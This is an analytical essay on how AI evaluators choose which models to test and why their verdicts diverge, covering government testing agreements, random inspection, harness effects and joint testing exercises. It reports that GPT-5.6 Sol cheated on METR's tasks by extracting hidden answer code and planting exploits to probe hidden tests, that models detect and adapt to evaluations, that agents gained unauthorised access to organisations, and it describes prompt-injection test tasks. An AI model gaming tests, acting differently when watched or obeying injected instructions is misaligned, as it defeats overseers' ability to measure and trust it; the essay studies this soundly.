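An evaluation body that has decided how to divide its time between cyber defence and hospitals still has to choose which models to test, and it has to reach them before the developer has committed to a launch. Selection is arbitrary when publicity, access or accident determines these choices instead of a stated rule. Breyer called this "random agenda selection", using "random" to mean haphazard. A statistically random draw, made from a complete list with known odds, follows a stated rule and is a fairly good defence against haphazard choice.

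### How a model reaches a tester

Most tests of closed models begin with the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024, covering models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding. They were still in force in May 2026, with updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major American laboratories were then taking part, a count that leaves out Meta.

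A developer that generally cooperates can still hold back a particular model. Before launching Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Anthropic gave access to some American organisations but not to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model.

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration built a framework for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relies on a single unnamed source, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The Commerce Department had also used export controls against Anthropic's models. KEYT, a California television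 station, reported that AI companies no longer knew which agency was in charge.

The framework was supposed to settle this by setting out how developers submit models under the White House order of 2 June. The administration finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials briefed the companies they had invited. Semafor reported industry concern that other firms might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. It also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had mostly missed the briefing and that a coalition of left and right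 wanted the framework published.

One known part of the framework is that the review applies only to closed models, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, probably to help American open models compete with Chinese ones. The rule is clear, but it is strange for a safety review because it exempts the releases that are hardest to undo. Without a review, government testers get an open-weight model only after release, when nobody can recall it. A developer could also avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, though few would give up their main product for that reason.

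Evaluators and governments take up other cases because of incidents or press attention. METR investigated OpenAI's agents because they had broken into Hugging Face, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Anthropic's Mythos prompted the White House to consider compulsory review in May. One much-discussed model with unusual hacking skills thus helped shape a policy for all models, and the classified test in the June order covers only cyber capability. Breyer described a similar pattern in the regulation of river pollution and radon.

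Incidents are much better evidence than headlines, but testers hear of them only if someone notices and reports them. After OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. A developer that never looked for such incidents would have attracted less scrutiny. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If that duty is enforced, developers should have less reason to stay silent.

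### What CAISI's record reveals

According to NIST, CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. Outsiders know this total, the companies with agreements and the broad fields of risk, but it is much harder for them to find out which models CAISI tested, which ones it asked for and did not get, and why it tested some before others. They also need the number of eligible releases to judge coverage, because 40 evaluations could cover nearly all of 45 models but only a fifth of 200.

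Less has been published since then. White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and in June they told it to stop publishing assessments. Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISI in the developers' own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, although those documents list vulnerabilities found by UK AISI. Perhaps CAISI found nothing, or perhaps it reported its findings privately and the developers left them out.

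Chinese models are prominent among the assessments that CAISI did publish. The article *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine widely used public benchmarks, in fields from cybersecurity to mathematics, and on an internal test called PortBench, in which a model translates command-line tools from one programming language to another. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the nine public tests, so this evaluation is easier to check than most.

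The prominence of Chinese models in CAISI's published reports could have an innocent explanation. CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model and has no developer's secrets to protect when it publishes the results, so its reports would cover Chinese models more even if it tested American and Chinese models equally often. But an agreement with a developer doesn't rule out publication, since the American and British institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

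The other explanation is policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. The plan therefore gives a reason for choosing Chinese models, but not for which ones or when. The instruction also makes the published reports a poor guide to the other cases. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek used American models, including the open-weight gpt-oss, as the baseline. If confidentiality were the whole explanation, CAISI would probably publish reports on American open-weight models about as readily as on Chinese ones.

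### Who tests first

Politico reported in late September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI did. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* repeats a senior American official's explanation that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story, says that a British official confirmed Politico's account.

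The request was therefore almost certainly made, but its effect is less clear. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. That fits the official's claim only if American testers had finished with Astra first. Mint says that Anthropic appears to have followed the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1. But Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, and British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Anthropic might therefore have withheld the model even without a request.

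On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the policy, and the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. Asked how durable this was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

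The American government had a legitimate reason to test first. A model that finds unknown flaws in software may find them in federal systems, and officials would want to fix those before more people used the model. But the order of testing can determine whether a second test happens at all. If the American review takes up most of the time before launch, British testers get only a few days or start when the model is released to the public. Transformer reports that UK AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss, so the loss could be considerable. The request is a clear case of arbitrary selection because it changed who could test a model, and then lapsed, without a published rule that either institute could cite.

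### Legal triggers and random inspection

A written rule can define which models or companies may be examined, and it can also govern which of those an examiner picks. Most AI laws only define which may be examined.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of this total is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens instead takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, though the two resulting models would be almost equally capable.

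The threshold misses models whose ability comes from better data or methods. It also doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering, which can greatly improve the results. A developer can avoid the threshold by stopping just short of it or by keeping the model out of the European market. The threshold is also too broad, since it now covers models far behind the frontier. By most estimates, GPT-4 had already crossed it in 2023.

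The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the Act's compute threshold, and a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects a concrete risk at EU level. An alert is one of the grounds on which the Office may run its own evaluation. Selecting models this way follows danger more closely than counting operations does, but the experts would probably miss a fault that appears only in a developer's internal logs, and a developer can reduce its chance of an alert by publishing less. If the panel relied heavily on news reports, it would also repeat the bias towards publicity.

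Illinois selects companies by revenue, and its $500 million threshold leaves out a laboratory that trains a very capable model with investors' money before it has much to sell. A developer might also try to stay under the threshold by putting its research in a separate company that earns little. California's SB 53 of 2025, which uses the same figure, blocks this by adding up the revenue of affiliated companies, but an independent firm could still train a model and let a larger partner earn the money from it. Revenue does at least indicate who can afford an audit, which is a reasonable concern for a law that makes the developer hire the auditor.

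Auditing has the most developed way of picking cases within the pool. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 such companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Its inspectors then choose particular audits, many because of signs of risk, such as complicated accounts or a poor record at the firm, and some at random. The audit firm has no say in which ones they choose. The random selection gives firms a reason to work carefully even for clients that show few signs of risk.

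The PCAOB warns that its inspection results don't represent all of a firm's work, because it looks for audits that are likely to have problems. It also doesn't inspect audits of most private companies, and until 2022 the Chinese authorities kept it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

Between 2015 and 2017, some senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworked the files before the inspectors arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. An AI developer that learned which model a tester had selected could similarly fix problems in that model and neglect the others.

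The PCAOB's method also depends on a legal right to see the files. If CAISI or UK AISI selected a model at random, its developer could refuse to hand it over. Random selection would still be useful if the institute published the refusals, since customers and legislators could then see which developers had declined.

### Drawing 5 releases out of 20

Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, and 3 have a fault that no outsider knows about. An evaluation body can examine 5 thoroughly, and assume for now that a thorough examination always finds the fault. There are C(20,5), or 15,504, ways to choose 5 models from 20. Of these, C(17,5), or 6,188, contain only sound models. If the body draws at random, it therefore catches at least one faulty model with probability

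1 − C(17,5)/C(20,5) = 1 − 6,188/15,504 ≈ 0.60.

If the developers choose the 5 models to be tested and know which models are faulty, they can offer 5 of the 17 sound ones, and the probability of testing a faulty model is zero. All five reports would be accurate, but a reader who took them as typical would wrongly conclude that the year's releases were safe.

If developers' choice of which models to submit for outside testing is unrelated to the models' faults, it is as good as a random draw. But the choice can be related to the faults even when developers don't know about them and don't mean to deceive anyone. A company in a hurry to release a model may skip outside testing and also miss more faults, so the models that are submitted will tend to be the better ones.

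A 60 per cent chance is not high, and it falls to about 45 per cent if each test finds a real fault only 70 per cent of the time. Even with perfect tests, the body would need to test 11 of the 20 to have more than a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty model.

Clues can improve on this. Suppose 5 of the 20 releases look suspicious because of, say, an incident or unusually high scores in hacking tests. Those 5 include 2 of the 3 faulty models if the clues are good, and none if the clues are misleading.

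| How the body uses its 5 examinations | Chance of a catch if the clues are good | Chance of a catch if they are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 suspicious releases | 100% | 0% |
| 3 of the suspicious releases and 2 of the other 15, both at random | 91% | 37% |
| 5 of all 20 at random | 60% | 60% |

The mixture gives the best overall chance when the probability that the clues are good lies between about 42 and 81 per cent. The body should follow the clues alone above that range and draw at random below it. Evaluators of frontier models rarely know how good their clues are, which favours a mixture like the PCAOB's.

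### The case for discretion

Evaluators are scarce, so they should first test the models that show evidence of danger. A model that has just broken out of a test environment should come before a routine update to a writing assistant, and choosing by lottery would waste some of the testers' time. A body also has to react quickly to incidents and can't wait for the next draw.

Developers can also game any published selection rule. They can train a model to just below a compute threshold, and if a body announced which signs it treats as suspicious, some developers would remove those signs without making the model safer. The US Internal Revenue Service faces the same problem. It keeps secret the formula that scores tax returns for audit, but it also audits a random sample, partly to check and update the formula. Without such a sample, an agency cannot learn which faults its selection method misses.

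This argument justifies some of the secrecy around the White House framework. A classified cyber threshold is harder to game, and a detailed description of the test might help attackers. But the argument doesn't justify hiding who is eligible, how a company applies or how long a review takes. A developer can't use that information to make a dangerous model look safe, and the firms at the August briefing already have it.

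An evaluator could sensibly give every frontier release a short test, and reserve longer examinations for suspicious releases and a few drawn at random. At 30 releases a year, the rate assumed earlier for five developers, the short tests seem manageable for a body with UK AISI's resources. Getting a complete list of models to draw from may be harder, because a developer can call a new model a minor update or use it internally for months without releasing it. A draw from public releases would miss an unreleased model even if it were the company's most capable.

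## Inconsistent verdicts on the same model

When two competent teams reach opposite verdicts on the same model, the developer can quote whichever finding it prefers, and a government that relies on one of the teams is partly relying on luck. A good rule for selecting which models to evaluate does not prevent this.

The teams' evaluations can diverge at many points. The model answers differently on different attempts. The harness determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. A human or AI judge applies a scoring rule to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no, and somebody decides how much weight the result deserves.

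Disagreement between evaluators is a failure only when they tested the same version of a model and asked the same question about it. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Two reports on the same product, written a month apart, could contradict each other and both be right.

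### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about professionals who disagree over identical cases. It distinguishes bias, the average error of a group of judges, from noise, the unwanted scatter among their judgements. Anyone can measure noise without knowing the right answer, which is useful in AI testing because nobody has a verified measure of how dangerous a model is.

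Their decomposition of noise carries over to model testing fairly directly:

| Part | Among criminal judges | Among evaluators of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | One judge gives longer sentences than another on average | One team's harness cuts every model off early, so all its scores are low |
| Pattern noise | A generally lenient judge is harsh on one type of crime | A harness suits one developer's models and handicaps another's |
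| Occasion noise | The same judge would give a different sentence on another day | The same team gets a different score when it repeats the test |

The squares of the three parts add up:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In one study the book relies on, 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was 7 years. The noise had a standard deviation of 3.4 years, with level noise and pattern noise at about 2.4 years each. Each judge saw each case only once, so the figure for pattern noise includes occasion noise. Evaluators who run each test once can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise either.

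Level noise is the easier kind to correct. If one team scores models X and Y at 60 and 50, and another scores them at 50 and 40, they agree about which model is more capable, and subtracting ten points from the first team's scores would reconcile them. If the second team's scores are instead 50 and 60, the teams have the same average but rank the models in opposite orders, and subtracting a fixed number of points from one team's scores won't reconcile them.

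Trained officials who apply the same statute can differ widely in their decisions, as asylum cases in the United States show. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88 per cent.

Comparing only Colombian applicants in one court helps rule out differences in caseload as the explanation for the gap. Overall grant rates could differ because one judge mostly hears people in detention, who rarely have lawyers, while another hears applicants from a country at war. Within a court, cases generally reach judges more or less at random, so two judges with many Colombian applicants should have seen similar cases. The cases wouldn't be identical, but a gap of 83 points is hard to attribute to chance.

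Comparisons between AI institutes need the same care. If CAISI reported more security flaws per model than UK AISI, CAISI might be the stricter tester, or it might have tested weaker models. The asylum figures show that a shared rule is not enough to make decisions alike, but they can't be used to estimate how noisy AI testing is, since a hacking test depends much less on whether the examiner believes a witness.

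### Variation between runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A model that works as an agent, planning steps and using tools by itself, makes thousands of these choices, and an early mistake can ruin the whole attempt.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the effect by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, each question in the GAIA benchmark 64 times. GAIA consists of research and reasoning tasks with short answers. They split the variation in results into *σ*_b², which comes from some questions being harder than others, and *σ*_w², which comes from a model's inconsistency on the same question. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the first part's share of the total:

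ICC = *σ*_b² / (*σ*_b² + *σ*_w²)

On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6 per cent of questions correctly with an ICC of 0.30, so about 70 per cent of the variation was inconsistency between runs. GPT-5 answered 44.2 per cent correctly, with an ICC of 0.63. Both models are old, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but evaluators can use the method on any model.

It also shows what repetition can achieve. With *n* questions and *T* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

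*σ*_b²/*n* + *σ*_w²/(*nT*)

More runs shrink only the second term. On GAIA's hardest level, which has 26 questions, GPT-5's figures give a standard error of about 9.7 percentage points after one run of each question and about 7.8 after 64 runs. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend adding questions before adding runs when the budget is fixed. The remaining 7.8 points matter to anyone who uses the 26 questions to estimate a wider ability. Two teams that use the same questions share that error, so it won't make their results differ.

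### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A harness can change a score by far more than this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It isn't a safety test, but its organiser, ARC Prize, ran the same model through two harnesses and published both sets of results.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the scores at each level of reasoning effort were:

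| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. The gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points depending on the effort setting, so adding a constant would not convert one score into the other. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low effort than with none, which is hard to explain and would have misled a team that tried only the low setting.

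OpenAI had already complained about the benchmark in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra now support OpenAI's main point.

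Readers easily lose track of which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which TNW had itself published without noting that the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. This reduces Astra's lead from about thirteen times Sol's score to about eight.

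ARC Prize defends both scores because they measure different things. The score from a common harness is better for comparing models from different developers, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to showing what a model can do with the features its developer offers.

For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because a serious attacker will use whatever features help. If a rule set the threshold at 80, a team using the Standard harness would clear Astra and a team using the Provider Adapter would flag it, though both had followed the rule. So a threshold is incomplete unless it specifies a harness, or at least requires the strongest one available. Letting developers choose would be risky, since they want high scores in advertisements and low ones in tests for danger.

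### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's results for Sol depended on the scoring rule. METR estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

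When METR (2026) tested Sol, the model cheated often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on that harness. Its estimate then depended on what it did with those attempts:

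| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6, though neither model would have behaved differently.

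Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have succeeded without it. Counting it as success credits Sol with software skills that it didn't show, though finding a hole in the test environment is also a skill, and a worrying one. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, which shows that the remaining tasks barely constrain the estimate.

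Two teams could disagree even if both counted cheating as failure, because the estimate depends on how much cheating they catch. A team that missed half of it would report a longer horizon than 11.3 hours. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI abilities both suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR's reasoning seems sensible, but its conclusion depended on a judgement about how to weigh these sources. Another team with the same three numbers could have trusted the trend less and declined to reach a conclusion.

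### The joint testing exercises

With Astra and Sol, one organisation's own methods gave different scores. The best public evidence of differences between organisations comes from the international network of government AI institutes, which has published three joint testing exercises. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on tests including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model initially scored 89.9 per cent on GSM8K in Singapore's testing, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the United States'. The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences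 to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their software extracted the final answer from its text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

The teams also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts. The margin of error was 0.4 points for Britain and 0.3 for the United States, so the 9.4-point gap between them was too large to be due to chance. But the teams tested only one model, so the results can't show whether the American method would raise every model's score by a similar amount, which would be level noise, or suits Llama in particular.

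Conditions for this comparison were unusually good. The tests were public, the model was open and the experts met every week, but the scores differed until the teams looked at each other's code. Institutes that test a closed model separately, under confidentiality agreements, would find it much harder to spot a parsing error.

Participants in the second exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. They also noticed that human annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, which is occasion noise in the term's original sense.

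The third exercise is the largest and concerns agents. It had two strands: Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on hacking. The results were published on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network designed the exercise to study testing methods, not to rank models. The full account, *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), identifies the models only by letters and states that their capabilities were not the primary focus.

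For the fraud and leakage strand, the participants prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group made innocent but risky requests, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions had no effect outside the test.

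Singapore ran two agents through these tasks, once in each language. Depending on the language, human annotators passed 33 to 57 per cent of Model A's attempts and 14 to 35 per cent of Model B's. Small gaps between languages mean very little, because the tools and translations sometimes failed and two percentage points is only about three of the 156 tasks.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, so a long list of participating countries does not mean there were many independent measurements. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote tasks and tools on fraud and annotated the Kiswahili results, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. The exercise therefore provides a good deal of evidence about disagreement over how to label a run, but much less about whether nine institutes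 working alone would reach the same verdict.

### AI judges and human annotators

Reading every step of every run takes people a long time, so evaluators increasingly give the work to a second AI model. In the third joint exercise, two AI judges decided whether each run passed or failed, and native speakers labelled the same runs. The larger judge, Model C, disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of runs, depending on the language. The smaller one, Model D, disagreed on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

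The AI judges made some clear errors. They classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent, and one judge recognised that an agent had started a harmful task but still labelled the run an "outright refusal". Other cases were more debatable. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partial compliance, while some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

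The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin. In Farsi, Model D was mostly too lenient on fraud but more often too strict on leaks. This is pattern noise, which an evaluator can't remove by lowering all of a judge's scores by the same amount.

The disagreement can easily change a verdict. Suppose humans pass 46 per cent of an agent's runs, which was Model A's average, and an AI judge disagrees with them on 25 per cent of all runs. In two-thirds of those disagreements, the judge passes a run that the humans failed. This adds 16.7 percentage points to the pass rate, while the other disagreements subtract 8.3, so the judge reports a pass rate of about 54 per cent. If the rule requires 50 per cent, the AI judge passes an agent that human annotators would fail.

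A raw rate of disagreement can also make a judge look better than it is. The two agents together passed about 35 per cent of their runs, so a judge that simply failed every run would have disagreed with the humans only about 35 per cent of the time. The worst figures for Models C and D, 36 and 41 per cent, are no better than that. Statisticians deal with this by using kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

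*κ* = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each pass half of all runs, they agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, so 65 per cent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.3. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of AI judges, cites one study in which their consistency across languages had an average kappa of about 0.3. In another study it cites, agreement between an AI judge and humans averaged 0.49 when the judge compared two answers and 0.31 when it assessed answers directly. Most safety tests need a direct assessment, because the question is whether a particular run was dangerous.

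Human labels are not a fully reliable standard either. Seah and colleagues report that annotators disagreed about whether some tasks were malicious, for instance whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators forced a pass or a fail where others marked the run as impossible to assess, and the published discrepancy rates exclude the runs that humans marked this way. The rates therefore measure how often humans and AI judges differ on the runs that people found possible to label, and part of that difference comes from the human labels.

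### How settings changed the hacking scores

In the hacking strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. They used 79 puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. They ran each puzzle ten times with standard settings and then changed one setting at a time.

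The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of baseline runs, the testers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 1.0 instead of the usual 0.7. Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of these attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench, and Model F in 56.5 and 8.2 per cent. A team that used only Intercode would find either model fairly good at hacking, while a team that used only Cybench would find it poor.

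In their closing summary, Seah and colleagues name Model F as the model sensitive to temperature, but their detailed results clearly indicate that it was Model E, so a reader who took settings from the summary would tune the wrong model. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39 per cent as the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's barely changed, possibly because the testers had also restricted the range of words it could choose from.

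Other changes made little difference. When the testers doubled the token limit per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million, almost no additional attempts succeeded. When they took away the tool for running Python, the models ran Python through the command line instead. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no statistically significant effect, although the confidence intervals were wide.

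Settings may matter more often than these results suggest, because the changes were mild and both models were weak enough that they often failed for other reasons. The institutes also did not vary whether a model's reasoning was retained, which made a large difference to Astra and Sol. Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a few representative tasks for each new model, which seems right given that the same change in temperature hurt one model and not the other.

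Across repeated attempts, Model E sometimes solved and sometimes failed 49 per cent of the Intercode puzzles, and Model F did the same on 57 per cent. A single attempt at any of these puzzles could therefore have succeeded or failed. The uncertainty in the overall score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

### Opposite verdicts near a threshold

A modest difference in scores matters most when a model is close to the line. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more, and a model's true score is 52. Two evaluators test it, each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5 points. Each of them measures a score below 50 with probability

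Φ((50 − 52)/5) = Φ(−0.4) ≈ 0.345,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They reach opposite verdicts if one is below the line and the other is not, which has probability

2 × 0.345 × 0.655 ≈ 0.45.

The two evaluators therefore contradict each other about 45 per cent of the time, though both are competent and unbiased. If the standard deviation falls from 5 to 2, each evaluator misses with probability 0.159 and they disagree about 27 per cent of the time. If the error comes entirely from variation between independent runs, that reduction requires about six times as many runs, since (5/2)² = 6.25.

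If a model's true score is 60 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, two institutes would disagree only about 4 per cent of the time. The rate of disagreement therefore depends on the mix of cases, as it does in the asylum courts. Two institutes that look consistent when most models are far from the threshold will look erratic in a year when several are close to it. An evaluator who measures 52 with this much error would do better to report a range of roughly 42 to 62 and call the result inconclusive.

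Two bodies can also disagree solely because their thresholds differ. If one sets the threshold at 50 and the other at 55, they will reach opposite verdicts on a model that scores 52, even if their tests are perfect.

More runs reduce only the error that varies from run to run. Suppose the model averages 54 on one team's harness and 48 on the other's. If scores have a standard deviation of 5, the teams reach opposite verdicts about 59 per cent of the time. If each team does 25 times as many runs, the standard deviation falls to 1 and they reach opposite verdicts about 98 per cent of the time. The extra runs measure each harness's average more precisely but don't close the gap between the averages. This happened with the British and American scores on SQuAD2.0, which were nine points apart with tiny margins of error.

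To resolve such a difference, the teams have to exchange harnesses or agree on which one fits the question. The same goes for the scoring rule and the judge. METR could not have settled whether cheating counts as success by running Sol more times.

### When evaluators agree and are wrong

In the example with a standard deviation of 5, both evaluators wrongly clear the model about 12 per cent of the time. This assumes their errors are independent, which is optimistic because evaluators often share benchmarks and software. For example, the joint exercise used code and agents from CAISI for the Cybench puzzles. Sharing code removes differences between harnesses but also gives every team the same bugs.

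Both models in the exercise failed Intercode's seventh puzzle on all ten attempts because the agents couldn't download a file it required, although the testers could open the file in a web browser. In another puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a direct result. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would probably have worked around the faults, but any team using the same environment would have underestimated these two models in the same way.

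A model that behaves differently when tested is a more serious source of shared error. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report of 2026 as finding that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. In the joint exercise, some agents appeared to realise that they were in a simulation. One invented personal details for a false application for a social security number while warning that such simulations called for responsible use.

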